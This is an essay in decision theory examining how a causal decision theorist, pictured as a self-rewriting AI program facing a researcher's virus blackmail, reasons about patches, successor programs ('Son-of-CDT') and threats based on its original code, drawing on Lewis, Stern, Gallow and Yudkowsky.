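Lewis's general account of counterfactuals rules out backtracking in most cases. On this account, roughly, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the supposition is true. Lewis ranked the criteria for similarity. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law, followed by matching the actual facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding small, local violations of law. Approximate resemblance to the actual facts counts for little or nothing.

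Suppose the agent actually stays as it is. In the most similar world where it installs the patch, history matches ours exactly until just before the decision, when a tiny violation of the laws of nature in the agent's hardware makes it choose differently. The archive contains the same code, so the researcher makes the same forecast and releases the virus. The forecast is wrong in that world, which is possible because the researcher's record of accuracy is not a law of nature. The backtracking world needs no violation of law, but its history has differed from ours since the programmers wrote the code, if not earlier. Lewis gave a long exact match more weight than avoiding a small violation, so the first world counts as more similar.

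Horgan need not accept Lewis's ranking, since people sometimes backtrack when they use counterfactuals. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Howard Sobel, is that making the predictor certain to be right makes no difference to Newcomb's problem, because an agent that takes one box would still have done better by taking both. This won't persuade anyone who backtracks, because "would have done better" is itself a counterfactual, and Sobel reads it without backtracking.

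A better reply starts from why the agent is asking. Carroll wants to call better plays in future, so he needs to know what a different call would have brought about, not what would have led him to make it. A CDT agent likewise wants to know what difference the patch would make. It can avoid the argument about language by using Lewis's formula with dependency hypotheses, which contains no counterfactuals. Ellery Eells, whom Stern quotes, thought Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT gives the right answers for the wrong reason. In his view, what matters is that the agent can't influence some state of the world, and a theory of how to interpret "would" captures this only indirectly.

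So the commitment does change in Horgan's counterfactuals, but only because he supposes that the original code was different. The agent can't cause that, so they aren't causal counterfactuals. Horgan could reply that they are still the ones an agent should use. The philosopher Michael Dummett argued similarly. He allowed that someone who has taken one box may be entitled to say "if I had taken both, I should have got $1,001,000", but he thought this was only a remark about how people use such sentences. He argued that it would be foolish, before choosing, to ignore the probability that taking both boxes will yield just $1,000.

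### Can the agent regard its rewrite as an intervention?

Stern's challenge concerns the arrow that Pearl's method cuts. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that causal and evidential decision theorists could accept the same rule for choosing and still disagree about whether a decision is an intervention. An intervention in this sense is a real cause that sets the choice from outside the graph, independently of the causes in it.

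Stern gives the example of Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for her Halloween zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is normally a sign of fatigue. But Moriah plans to use dye, for reasons unrelated to her iron levels, so she can regard her choice as an intervention and stop worrying about fatigue.

The agent in retro blackmail is in a different position, because its decision comes from the code that the researcher reads. Stern argues that an agent can't regard itself as intervening when it faces a perfect predictor, meaning one whose prediction matches the choice in every possible case. An intervention would be something outside the graph that could change the choice without changing the prediction. If that were possible, the prediction could differ from the choice, and the predictor wouldn't be perfect. Stern concludes that the agent should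 use ordinary conditional probabilities and take one box. By the same argument, the agent in retro blackmail should install the patch.

An occasional wrong forecast doesn't necessarily restore the agent's ability to intervene. Stern imagines a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time and fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The person choosing has no control over the air pressure, so the errors give her no reason to think she is intervening. Likewise, if a researcher's forecasts fail only when a disk fault corrupts the archive, the failures give the agent no reason to think it is intervening. The agent needs some reason to think its own deliberation could depart from what the original code would lead the researcher to expect.

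It may be unsure about this. Stern first considers a weighted average, in which C is the agent's credence that its choice is an intervention. The causal calculation gets weight C and the evidential calculation gets weight 1 − C. With a predictor who is 95 per cent accurate, this average favours two boxes only if C is above 899/900, or about 99.9 per cent. For the agent in the example above, whose researcher is right 90 per cent of the time:

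Expected loss with the patch = 99C + 15(1 − C)

Expected loss without the patch = 66C + 90(1 − C)

The patch is better when C is below about 0.69. The threshold is lower than in Newcomb's problem because being wrong about the patch costs $50 million, while leaving the transparent box costs only $1,000. Stern then replaces the simple average with a rule that distinguishes between ways of failing to intervene. The new rule gives the same result in this example because the original code is the only background cause in question.

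A defender of CDT can't avoid the problem by leaving the original code out of the graph. What counts as an intervention does depend on the graph's variables, and Stern notes that nothing would count as one in a complete graph of a deterministic universe. But Pearl's method requires a graph to include every common cause of its variables. Without the original code, the graph couldn't explain the correlation between the rewrite and the forecast.

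Some causalists reply that an agent whose choice is already determined has no decision to make, so it doesn't matter what a theory of choice recommends. Stern, following Dummett, rejects this because the agent doesn't yet know what it will do and will do whatever it decides, so it still has possibilities to rule out. This seems right for a computer program, which still has to deliberate to reach a result that its code may already determine.

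Another reply, as Stern describes it in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, is that deliberating agents must represent their choices as independent of the other factors in the graph "even when they actually aren't". Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a person's present choice is, for that person, irrelevant to any past event, although other people may treat it as a sign of the past. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, holds that someone who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about her own acts on earlier evidence about what she will do. This view is easier to accept for humans, who rarely have conclusive evidence about their next decision. An agent that can read its own original code might be able to prove what it will decide, and would then have to deliberate as if it hadn't.

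Barnett, also drawing on Joyce, replies more simply that Pearl's interventions are best understood as suppositions. Cutting the arrow from the original code is a step in a calculation, and the agent need not believe that anything has really broken the connection. People often suppose things they know won't happen. If this is right, an agent whose code fully determines its rewrite can still form the causal counterfactual, which holds the threatener's commitment fixed. Stern's argument then bears on whether an agent that knows where its decision comes from should use that counterfactual to choose.

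## Does the time of the commitment matter, or where its information comes from?

In retro blackmail, the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus after the agent has had its chance to install the patch, but a CDT agent still treats that decision as fixed. This is a counterexample to the idea that a CDT agent should be able to influence any threat that is still in the future. People often suggest that idea when they defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by saying that the prediction is in the past and nobody can change the past.

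The age of the information isn't quite what matters either, although in retro blackmail the researcher's information is old and the commitment is new. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that "predicted" need not mean "predicted in advance", since scientists credit new theories with predicting things that people have already observed. Newcomb's problem only requires that the chooser has no effect on the prediction. Predicting early is one good way to ensure this, but the predictor could also make the prediction during the choice or afterwards.

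Lewis adds that nobody has to predict anything. It's enough that the money depends on the outcome of some process, if that outcome could support a prediction. His main example is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation and sees what it does. Retro blackmail could work this way too. A month after the real agent's rewrite, a machine could run the original code through the whole sequence and release the virus if the simulated agent ends up paying. No one would have formed a belief about the agent, but a CDT agent that knew about the machine would do the same calculation as before.

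### Commitment, information and code

Three questions about a threat need separate answers: when the threatener commits, when it gathers its information, and which version of the agent's code, if any, the commitment depends on. They are easy to confuse because the answers usually go together. For example, if a threatener reads the agent's current program and commits immediately, the commitment, the information and the version of the code all come from before the rewrite, or all from after it.

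The table lists seven versions of the case of the researcher with the virus. The sums of money are unchanged. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the agent has the chance to install the patch. The verdicts assume that the agent isn't certain of being left alone.

| What the researcher does | Commits | Gathers information | Code the commitment depends on | What a CDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
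| Copies the original code, waits, then decides (retro blackmail) | After | Before | Original | Stays as it is |
| Copies the original code and decides at once | Before | Before | Original | Stays as it is |
| Steals the original code from an archive after the rewrite | After | After | Original | Stays as it is |
| Reads the program the agent is now running | After | After | Rewritten | Installs the patch |
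| Builds a machine that will later read the running program and act on it | Before | After | Rewritten | Installs the patch |
| Foresees the rewrite itself, for example in a crystal ball | Before | Before | Rewritten | Installs the patch |
| Releases the virus against everyone without looking | Either | Never | None | Stays as it is |

The agent installs the patch exactly when the commitment depends on the code it will be running after the rewrite. The dates on which the researcher gets the information and commits aren't enough to determine whether it does. A researcher who copies the original code and commits at once has the same two dates as one who uses a crystal ball, but the agent installs the patch only against the crystal ball. Likewise, it installs the patch against a researcher who reads the running program but not against one who steals the archived original code, even though the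 dates are the same.

Soares and Fallenstein divide Newcomblike problems by when they began. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time *t* in the way CDT recommends will do well in problems that begin after *t* and badly in those that began before. If the researcher steals the archive after the rewrite, the theft, the forecast and the virus all come after *t*, and only the original code is older. The problem still counts as having begun before *t*, because it began when that code came into existence.

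The machine that reads the running program shows that an agent can still influence the outcome of an early commitment. Suppose the researcher builds the machine at 6am, sets it to inspect the agent at 8am and release the virus if the agent would pay, and then throws away the off switch. The researcher is bound to this rule from 6am, but its outcome depends on what the machine finds at 8am. An agent that can install the patch at 7am will therefore do so. I don't think it matters much whether the real commitment happens at 6am or at 8am, when the virus is released or not, because the agent does the same calculation either way. If the researcher had set the machine to release the virus at 8am regardless of what it found, the patch would be useless.

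Leaving its code unpatched also seems sensible for the agent when the researcher attacks everyone without looking at their code, because the patch can't deter such a researcher. In the causal calculation, a commitment that depends only on the agent's original code is no different from one that depends on no code.

### Two scans of the same agent

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article that argues against CDT, gives the clearest example. An agent follows CDT until 7am, when it gains the power to rewrite its own code. At 9am it will face Newcomb's problem. The predictor, an alien called Omega, makes its prediction at 9am from a scan of the agent taken at either 6am or 8am.

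As Arbital stresses, Omega expects to meet the same algorithm at 9am whether it scans the agent at 6am or at 8am. The 8am scan shows the agent after it has rewritten itself, and from the 6am scan Omega can work out how the agent will rewrite itself. But at 7am, the agent thinks that rewriting itself will influence a prediction based on the 8am scan but not one based on the 6am scan. It therefore wants its later self to take one box if the scan is at 8am and both boxes if it was at 6am.

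It's simple to replace the boxes with the virus. Suppose a researcher will decide at 9am whether to deploy it, and always forecasts correctly. In millions of dollars, the agent at 7am expects to lose:

| | Scan at 6am | Scan at 8am |
|---|---|---|
| With the patch | 150p | 0 |
| Without the patch | 100p | 100 |

Unless the agent is certain that p is zero, it installs the patch if the scan is at 8am and doesn't if the scan was at 6am. The commitment comes two hours after the rewrite in both columns, so its timing doesn't explain the difference.

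A CDT agent can install the patch when the forecast comes from the 8am scan and decline it when the forecast comes from the 6am scan, even if the 6am scan is better evidence. In practice the earlier scan would often be worse evidence, because the researcher has to work out what the agent will do at 7am instead of reading off what it did, and the agent might learn something at 6.30 that the scan doesn't contain. But suppose the 8am scan gives a correct forecast just 61 per cent of the time, whichever way the agent decides. The agent expects to lose 0.39 × 150 = $58.5 million with the patch and 0.61 × 100 = $61 million without it, so it installs the patch. If the forecast comes from a 6am scan that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the agent doesn't install it, although agents facing that scan would lose an average of $150,000 each with the patch and $99.9 million each without it.

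The verdict also depends on when the agent decides. An agent that could rewrite itself at 5am would believe it could still influence the 6am scan, so it would install the patch. In Arbital's example, before Omega arrives, a CDT agent might pay an assistant $100, or even $100,000, to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the transparent box behind. After Omega has made its prediction, the same agent would pay $100 to make the assistant go away, even if it believes that Omega foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

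This matters for the patch because the agent may later want to remove it. Suppose the agent installs the patch at 7am, but the rest of its code still follows CDT and the agent can still edit itself. By 8.30 the scan is over and nothing the agent does can affect it. If the agent has any doubt about whether the virus is coming, it will want to delete the patch. An accurate researcher will have foreseen the deletion from the 8am scan and will deploy the virus. To work, a patch installed at 7am must therefore also stop the agent from removing it at 8.30.

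### Snapshots and distant threateners

An early exchange on this question appears in the comments under *Decision Theories*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong. The author had written that an agent that starts out with CDT will rewrite itself to care only about other agents' decisions made after the rewrite. A commenter guessed that the dividing line is whether those decisions causally depend on the physical event of the rewrite, rather than when they are made.

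One of the commenter's examples was agents so far away that no signal can reach them in time. Suppose a threatener four light years from here has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can install the patch today, and the threatener decides tomorrow whether to commit. News of the patch would take at least four years to reach the threatener, so a CDT agent treats the commitment as fixed even though it comes a day after the rewrite. According to relativity, when two events are too far apart for light from either to reach the other, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. They still agree about whether one could have caused the other. Unlike a rule based on causes, a rule based on dates would therefore give different advice depending on whose clock the agent used.

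In the commenter's other example, two agents each take a snapshot of a third just before it rewrites itself, and both can predict from the snapshot what it will do. The first waits and responds to the rewritten agent's observed behaviour, while the second responds to what it inferred from the snapshot. They reach the same conclusions, but the rewritten agent will treat them differently, because only the first is responding to something the rewrite caused.

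If both are threateners, the difference leaves the agent worse off. The agent will install the patch to deter the one that watches but not to deter the one that infers, even though an accurate inference would have led that threatener to leave a patched agent alone too. The watcher needn't learn anything by watching. It could already be certain of what it will see but have a policy of acting on the observation instead of its prediction.

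The post's author accepted the correction and explained that they had made the original sentence a little less accurate so that it would be easier for beginners. The commenter then asked whether anyone understood the effect well enough to call it obviously correct, and the author conceded that they didn't, though it seemed valid informally. The causal graph of retro blackmail supports the commenter's guess.

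### Predictions from genes

A threatener can gather its information late and still be beyond the agent's influence, if the facts it relies on were fixed early enough. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives an extreme example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes, and perhaps on the state of the universe when the agent was born. A commitment made after birth to take one box has no causal effect on such a prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes even when the agent plans ahead.

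The paper uses this to argue that the *ex ante* optimal policy, the one a CDT agent would have committed to beforehand, depends on how long beforehand the commitment is made. We could in principle take a point of view from before the agent was born and imagine intervening on its genes, in which case CDT favours genes that lead to taking one box.

Meacham's predictor, who acts before the agent is born, has the same effect, but a predictor who uses genes need not have acted yet. An extortionist might plan to take a blood sample tomorrow and threaten only people whose DNA suggests that they give in. Resolving tonight to stand firm won't change the sample. But if the victim could edit the relevant genes tonight, the edit would show up in tomorrow's blood, and CDT would approve of it for the same reason it approves of installing the patch before an 8am scan.

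I don't expect anyone to run this kind of extortion successfully. Real genes are a poor guide to a particular decision, whereas an agent's original code may determine it completely. Lewis notes that the two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem even if the predictor is barely better than chance, because the transparent box holds so little compared with the million. In the virus case, they disagree about the patch only if the forecast is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

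### When the threatener foresees the rewrite

In the reverse case, the commitment comes first and the agent can still influence it. Suppose the researcher has a working crystal ball. At 8am they look into it to see whether the agent will install the patch at noon. At 9am they deploy the virus if they saw no patch. The agent decides at noon, and any demand arrives at 1pm.

What the agent does at noon causes what the researcher saw at 8am, which in turn determined whether the researcher launched the virus. The commitment is therefore an effect of the rewrite, even though it was made three hours earlier. If the agent installs the patch, the researcher will have seen this and not launched the virus. If it doesn't, the virus has been live since 9am and the agent will pay $100 million, so CDT recommends the patch.

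Bourne and Caddick Bourne make the same observation about Newcomb's problem in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024). If the predictor works by perceiving the future choice, or by hearing from people who will witness it, the chooser can cause the million to be in the box by taking one box. Causal and evidential decision theorists will then both take one box. Some philosophers would not call this a Newcomb problem.

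Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* gives the most careful treatment of such cases. It defines foreknowledge as knowledge about the future that the future events cause. Gallow's rule holds fixed everything that the choice doesn't causally affect, regardless of when it happens. In his cases the decision-maker has the foreknowledge, but the rule applies equally well when a threatener has it.

Gallow uses a story about two Christmas presents to explain why we can't just hold the past fixed. One contains the year's most popular toy and the other contains a lump of coal. One is for you and the other is for your sister. You have a sticker to put on either present, and your choice doesn't affect who opens which. An oracle who can see the future tells you that the present you will put the sticker on contains the toy.

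The oracle's announcement that the present with the sticker contains the toy depended on where you were going to put the sticker. If you had put it on the other present, she would have said that the one with the sticker contained the coal. So even though the announcement is already in the past, putting the sticker on your own present doesn't guarantee that it contains the toy. Santa's choice of presents is also in the past, but the sticker has no influence on it, so it stays fixed. The researcher's glimpse of noon is like the oracle's announcement, and a forecast from an archived copy of the code is like Santa's choice.

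Information from the future makes a threat open to influence only if the threatener acts on it. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a case from the philosopher Nikk Effingham, who takes it from Daniel Nolan. You are at an archaeological dig and badly want a certain statue. Tomorrow's newspaper, which has reached you today, reports that a person with one thumb finds it. Everyone at the dig has two thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks that even a causal decision theorist should use them to cut off a thumb. If the report is true, you can't find the statue while you have both thumbs.

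Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that this is only half of what causal dependence requires. It would also have to be true that if you cut off your thumb you would find the statue, and Effingham's argument doesn't establish that. Cutting off your thumb might make the report fit you without bringing you any closer to the statue. I think they are right, and the same is true of an agent that reads in next week's paper that the researcher spared a patched agent. If the researcher is still working from the archive, installing the patch makes the agent fit the description but has no effect on the researcher, so CDT still recommends against it.

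The crystal ball case gets harder if the agent learns about the virus before it decides, say because the demand arrives at 10am instead of 1pm. The agent can infer from the live virus that the researcher saw no patch at noon, which gives it foreknowledge of its own decision. Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern have each proposed a theory that departs from ordinary CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge. In Stern's theory, the agent holds the foreknown fact fixed while it compares its options. The virus is then live either way, the patch costs $150 million instead of $100 million, and the agent should stay as it is. Hitchcock's theory gives the same result through different reasoning.

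Gallow rejects this reasoning. Suppose an oracle tells you that you are about to take $1 when you could have had $100. Gallow says you should still take the $100, because your belief that you will take the $1 counts as knowledge only if you do take it. Likewise, the agent knows that the virus is live, but not that it would have been live whatever the agent did at noon.

Applying Gallow's preferred version of CDT to the agent that has seen the virus gives an odd result. Let c be the agent's probability that it will install the patch anyway, and suppose the crystal ball is almost never wrong. If the agent does install the patch, this must be one of the rare failures, and it loses $150 million. If it doesn't, the crystal ball was right, and it would also have been right about a patch, so installing one would have cost nothing. In millions of dollars:

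Expected loss with the patch = 150c

Expected loss without the patch = 100

The patch looks better as long as c is below two-thirds. But an agent that becomes convinced it will install the patch should conclude that the crystal ball has failed, and it would then prefer not to install it. Gallow finds the same instability in other foreknowledge cases and considers it a real defect of CDT, but an old one. It already occurs in Death in Damascus, where Death waits for a traveller in whichever of two cities he predicted the traveller would choose, so the more the traveller leans towards one city, the better the other looks.

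Gallow observes that someone who thinks foreknowledge from a crystal ball is impossible can still ask what would be rational for a person who took it seriously. The case is a useful test for threats because a CDT agent that treated the past as fixed would turn down the patch at noon, whereas one that follows the causal rule installs it.

### A threatener that may use either version of the code

A real agent might not know which version of its code a threatener will use. Suppose the researcher relies only on the original code with probability λ, and otherwise inspects the program that the agent is running after its chance to rewrite itself. The inspection is always accurate. As before, p is the probability that a forecast from the original code leads the researcher to release the virus. In millions of dollars:

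Expected loss with the patch = 150λp

Expected loss without the patch = 100λp + 100(1 − λ)

With the patch, an inspection can't harm the agent, and the agent can lose money only if the researcher uses the original code. Without the patch, an inspection always leads to the virus. The patch is better when 50λp < 100(1 − λ), or equivalently when λ < 2/(2 + p).

If the agent is sure that the forecast will go against it, p is 1, so it compares 150λ with 100 and installs the patch when λ is less than two-thirds. If p is 0.5, it installs the patch when λ is less than 0.8, and if p is 0.2, when λ is less than about 0.91. A CDT agent can therefore install the patch even if it thinks the researcher is more likely than not to use the old code and is sure that the resulting forecast will go against it.

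The threshold of two-thirds is the demand divided by the damage. If the researcher demanded $30 million instead of $100 million, with the same virus, the agent would install the patch only when λ was below 0.2, because it would gain much less from deterring an inspection. Mistakes by the researcher also lower the threshold. If the inspection is right only 90 per cent of the time, the threshold for the original $100 million demand falls from two-thirds to 0.6.

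These figures take p as given. Suppose instead that the forecast from the original code is accurate and allows for the agent's uncertainty about λ. When λ is below two-thirds, the agent installs the patch even if p is 1. An accurate researcher foresees this, so p falls to zero, and the agent ends up with the patch and no virus. The chance of an inspection protects the agent from both kinds of researcher, although it expected to deter only one of them.

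When λ is above two-thirds, both of retro blackmail's self-consistent outcomes are possible, but the good one can now survive some doubt. When the researcher had only the original code, the slightest doubt was enough to stop the agent from installing the patch. If λ is 0.9, the agent installs it as long as p is below about 0.22. Even a 1 per cent chance of inspection is worth $1 million to a patched agent, which is enough to outweigh a 2 per cent chance that the researcher's forecast goes wrong.

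The same calculation applies to an agent that faces several threateners, each with a separate virus. If it expects the worst from those who use the original code, it installs the patch when there are fewer than two of them for every one who will read its running program. If there is one of each, it expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $200 million without it. If the threatener using the original code foresees the patch, the agent loses nothing.

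An agent that would otherwise reject the patch could also try to lower λ by installing the patch and then sending the researcher a verifiable copy of its new code. The researcher's decision may then depend on the rewrite. If the delivery were certain to work, it would benefit the agent as much as deleting the archive. This is impossible in Retro blackmail because the researcher has only the original code. Outside the thought experiment, the researcher would have to be willing to look at the new code for this to work.

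## What does a causal agent rewrite itself into, and which threats does it still obey?

The patch deals with a single threat. A CDT agent that expects to meet many predictors could instead replace its whole decision procedure, and the result, Son-of-CDT, would have to deal with every later threat. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that rewrote itself at time t would install a program that will "forevermore optimize" by causal counterfactuals constructed at t. Years later, that program would still be working out what would have been best to install at t.

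### A moving standpoint

Soares and Fallenstein reach this conclusion from the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. The agent can rewrite itself at t = 1, someone copies it at t = 2, and both programs can rewrite themselves again at t = 3 before they play at t = 4. As before, at t = 1 the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate. If it missed that chance, it would not do so at t = 3, although it wants the same thing at both times.

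Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of constructing counterfactuals. A CDT agent's target changes over time because the agent reconstructs its counterfactuals each time it decides, and by t = 3 it can no longer affect the copy's behaviour.

At t = 1, the agent can foresee this drift and has a reason to prevent it. If it installed cooperation but otherwise went on following CDT, it would remove the cooperation at t = 3. It needs a successor that still judges its options from the standpoint of t = 1. Such a successor could make each later decision like this:

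1. Recall the causal situation at t, when the rewrite took place.
2. List the rules that the agent could have installed then, where a rule gives an action for each thing the successor might observe.
3. Work out what installing each rule at t would have caused, and pick the best.
4. Check what has actually happened since, and do what that rule prescribes.

This is policy selection (choosing a whole rule instead of one action after observing), carried out from a fixed moment.

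The successor also continues to favor whoever the agent cared about at the time of the rewrite. Suppose the two programs will know which is the original, and the agent at t = 1 cares only about what the original gets. Its best rewrite makes the original defect and the copy cooperate, so that the original gets 3, the payoff for defecting alone, and the copy gets 0. The copy will follow this rule even though it gains nothing from doing so.

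### Which threats the successor refuses

Arbital's *Son of CDT* uses logical correlation to describe Son-of-CDT, the agent that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent rewrites itself into. Two processes are logically correlated if their results match because they carry out the same calculation, whether or not either affects the other. An agent using updateless decision theory chooses as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its choice. Son-of-CDT does so only for things that are also causally downstream of its creation. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examined Son-of-CDT itself, and both if the predictor examined the earlier CDT agent.

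Son-of-CDT follows logical decision theory for correlations that the rewrite causes, and CDT for all others. The usual summary simplifies this by separating correlations formed after the rewrite from those formed earlier. Suppose that a month after the rewrite, a researcher who has had no contact with the agent happens to write an identical program and uses it to forecast whether the agent will pay. The rewrite didn't cause this correlation, so Son-of-CDT follows CDT and pays, even though the correlation is new.

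The virus example shows why a CDT agent would choose this rule. The table compares three programs the agent could be running after t. Losses are in millions of dollars, and p is the agent's probability that a forecast based on its original code will lead the researcher to release the virus.

| Program after t | Loss if the researcher reads this program | Expected loss if the researcher uses the original code, as a CDT agent calculates it | Loss if the researcher uses the original code and forecasts correctly |
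|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT | 100 | 100p | 100 |
| Refuses every demand | 0 | 150p | 0 |
| Refuses unless the forecast came from the original code | 0 | 100p | 100 |

The agent chooses using the two middle columns. By those figures, the last program does at least as well as ordinary CDT against both researchers, and better against the one who reads the running program. It also does better than refusing every demand whenever p is above zero. The final column shows what the agent will actually lose to an accurate researcher, and the program that refuses every demand loses the least.

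So Son-of-CDT refuses a blackmailer who has read its current code, even if the virus is already live and refusing will cost it $150 million, because, as judged at t, a rule of refusing would deter such blackmailers. It pays in retro blackmail because no rule installed at t could have changed what the researcher read.

Son-of-CDT would, however, resist a second round of retro blackmail. Suppose the agent turns itself into Son-of-CDT on Monday. A researcher copies the new program on Tuesday, the agent can rewrite itself again on Wednesday, and the researcher decides on Thursday based only on Tuesday's copy. An ordinary CDT agent would treat Tuesday's copy as beyond its control and would pay. Son-of-CDT still judges from Monday's standpoint, and Monday's rewrite affects Tuesday's copy. It therefore keeps its refusal on Wednesday, and a researcher who foresees this doesn't release the virus.

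### Why later rewrites keep the same cut-off

According to Arbital, any further agents that Son-of-CDT creates will also treat the moment when the CDT agent first wrote the code as special. For example, on Wednesday the successor could move its cut-off forward to that day, but it would then pay the researcher who copied it on Tuesday. Judged from Monday, that would cost $100 million that the present rule saves. It could instead move the cut-off back and refuse threats that use the original code as well. Judged from Monday, that would add $50p million to its expected loss, for the same reason that the original agent turned down the patch. It therefore leaves the cut-off where it is.

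A CDT agent that can already rewrite itself therefore has a reason to do so soon. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance on any given day that a capable blackmailer will copy the running program. A copy made after the agent has become Son-of-CDT shows a program that refuses to pay, but a copy made while it still follows CDT shows one that pays, and the agent will later see no point in rewriting itself to refuse that blackmailer. Each day's delay costs it about $1 million in expectation. An archive of the original code remains dangerous even if the agent rewrites itself quickly, because a blackmailer can use the archive at any time.

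Other kinds of pressure besides blackmail can work this way. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a way to split $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder forecasts from the proposer's original code that its successor, Son-of-CDT, will give in to a firm demand, and so commits to refusing anything below $9.99. Son-of-CDT treats the commitment as settled, offers $9.99 and keeps one cent. If the proposer's original code had led it never to offer more than $5, a responder that forecast this accurately would have had no reason to make the demand.

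This demand is easy to defeat, though, because the proposer gains so little by giving in. Suppose the proposer can't tell whether the responder relies on the proposer's original code or will look at its current program, and that a responder who looks will accept $5. If the proposer limits itself to offers of $5, it loses one cent if the demand is already fixed and gains $4.99 if the responder looks. It will adopt the limit if it thinks the chance that the responder will look is more than 0.2 per cent.

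### When a more precise rewrite does worse

Son-of-CDT can treat threateners differently only if it can tell them apart. If a demand arrives with no sign of which code the researcher used, the successor needs one rule for both cases, and the choice is again between refusing every demand and paying every demand. As before, let λ be the probability that the researcher uses only the original code, with an accurate inspection of the current program otherwise. If the agent can learn which happened before it has to pay, it has three options:

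Expected loss if it refuses every demand = 150λp

Expected loss if it pays every demand = 100λp + 100(1 − λ)

Expected loss if it refuses only after an inspection = 100λp

A CDT agent prefers the selective rule unless p is 0 or λ is 0 or 1. Refusing everything looks just as good if p or λ is 0, and paying everything looks just as good if λ is 1.

Suppose λ is 0.5. An agent that can't distinguish the two cases rewrites itself to refuse every demand, because deterring an inspection is worth more than the extra $50 million it might lose. A researcher who forecasts correctly from the original code foresees this and leaves the agent alone, so the agent loses nothing. An agent that can distinguish the cases installs the selective rule. The researcher foresees that too and releases the virus whenever they rely on the original code, so this agent loses an average of $50 million.

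The better-informed agent has every option the other has, plus one more. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests as a principle of practical rationality that a prudent agent shouldn't do worse because it has more freedom of action. A defender of CDT can answer that the agent isn't using its freedom badly, since the selective rule is the better one to have once the forecast is fixed. On that view, the extra option harms the agent only because the researcher can foresee that the agent will take it.

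### Could the successor take some other form?

Some contributors to online discussions doubt that a CDT agent would write a program with a cut-off. CDT recommends whichever successor will cause the best results, which depends on what other agents are around. If powerful strangers were going to reward programs that choose in alphabetical order, a CDT agent would write such a program.

Yudkowsky makes the same concession with the Alphabetical Box problem. A superintelligence offers a parent a choice between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It can read her thoughts, and it will kill her daughter unless she picks a box because it comes first in the alphabet. Taking box A to save the child doesn't count, because that is still choosing by consequences. A parent who can edit her own code should add an exception for that hour and that pair of boxes. According to Yudkowsky,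 the exception is a sensible response to a strange threat and doesn't show that alphabetical choice is rational.

We therefore can't say what Son-of-CDT looks like without assuming something about its surroundings. The usual summary is plausible for what Yudkowsky calls decision-determined problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined if the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Retro blackmail is too, because the researcher cares only about whether the agent will pay.

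The objection is much weaker against threats aimed at the original code. Other parties can reward or punish a choice of successor only by responding to something that the choice affects. A researcher working from the archive responds to nothing the choice affects, so p is the same for every program the agent might write. A CDT agent therefore doesn't expect any successor, however odd, to deter this researcher.

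When a forecast comes from the old code, CDT doesn't count the better results the new agent gets as effects of the handover. This answers one form of the objection, in which a CDT agent wants to produce as many paperclips as possible and can hand over to an agent that follows logical decision theory without any cut-off. According to this objection, CDT should recommend creating the new agent because it would do better in problems that began before the handover. That would be right if creating the new agent made predictors examine it and revise their forecasts.

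Unrelated incentives could still change what the agent writes. An exception for old code might make the program longer, harder to check or less attractive to customers. If avoiding the exception is worth more than $50p million to the agent, it will write a successor that refuses every demand. With p at 0.001, any saving above $50,000 would be enough. A researcher who foresaw this would not blackmail the agent, so an agent that thinks retro blackmail very unlikely might escape it because even a small saving was reason enough to leave out the exception.

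Critics also ask what counts as a successor. An agent can help create other programs in many ways, such as by advising a programmer. Some human programmers follow CDT, so a threatener that singled out everything descended from a CDT agent might have to threaten almost every AI system. This is a good objection to the idea that others could exploit Son-of-CDT because of its ancestry alone. But the researcher in retro blackmail only needs to know what the original code will lead to and whether the resulting agent will pay, which doesn't require a definition of ancestry. A long chain of intermediate programs makes that harder to forecast, but it doesn't give the CDT agent at the start a reason to refuse.

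### "A large class of problems"

This seems to conflict with the abstract of Yudkowsky's paper, where he claims that a causal agent able to modify itself will choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker "on a large class of problems". Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, an early logical decision theory.

The argument uses two imaginary agents. Gloria, faced with any decision-determined problem, works out which kind of decision-maker fares best in it and decides as that kind would. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem without planning to beforehand. Reena follows CDT but can bind herself to resolutions. If she knows that Newcomb's problem is coming, she resolves to take one box, because the predictor will detect the resolution. If she knows only that some problem of this sort is coming, she can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. And if she might meet one without warning, she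 can make the same resolution for every decision-determined problem she encounters. Reena needs no resolution for problems whose outcome depends only on the actions the agent has performed, because CDT already gives the best answer to them. Yudkowsky concludes that she turns herself wholly into Gloria.

This goes too far if "every problem" includes retro blackmail. Reena makes each resolution because it will change both what she does and what the predictor expects. Yudkowsky describes her as looking ahead before the predictor moves. She can do that in retro blackmail, where the researcher moves after her, but she still finds no reason to resolve because the researcher uses code from before her resolution. By her own calculation, she would do better to imitate Gloria except when a forecast came from her old code. That exception saves her $50p million and makes her Son-of-CDT instead of Gloria.

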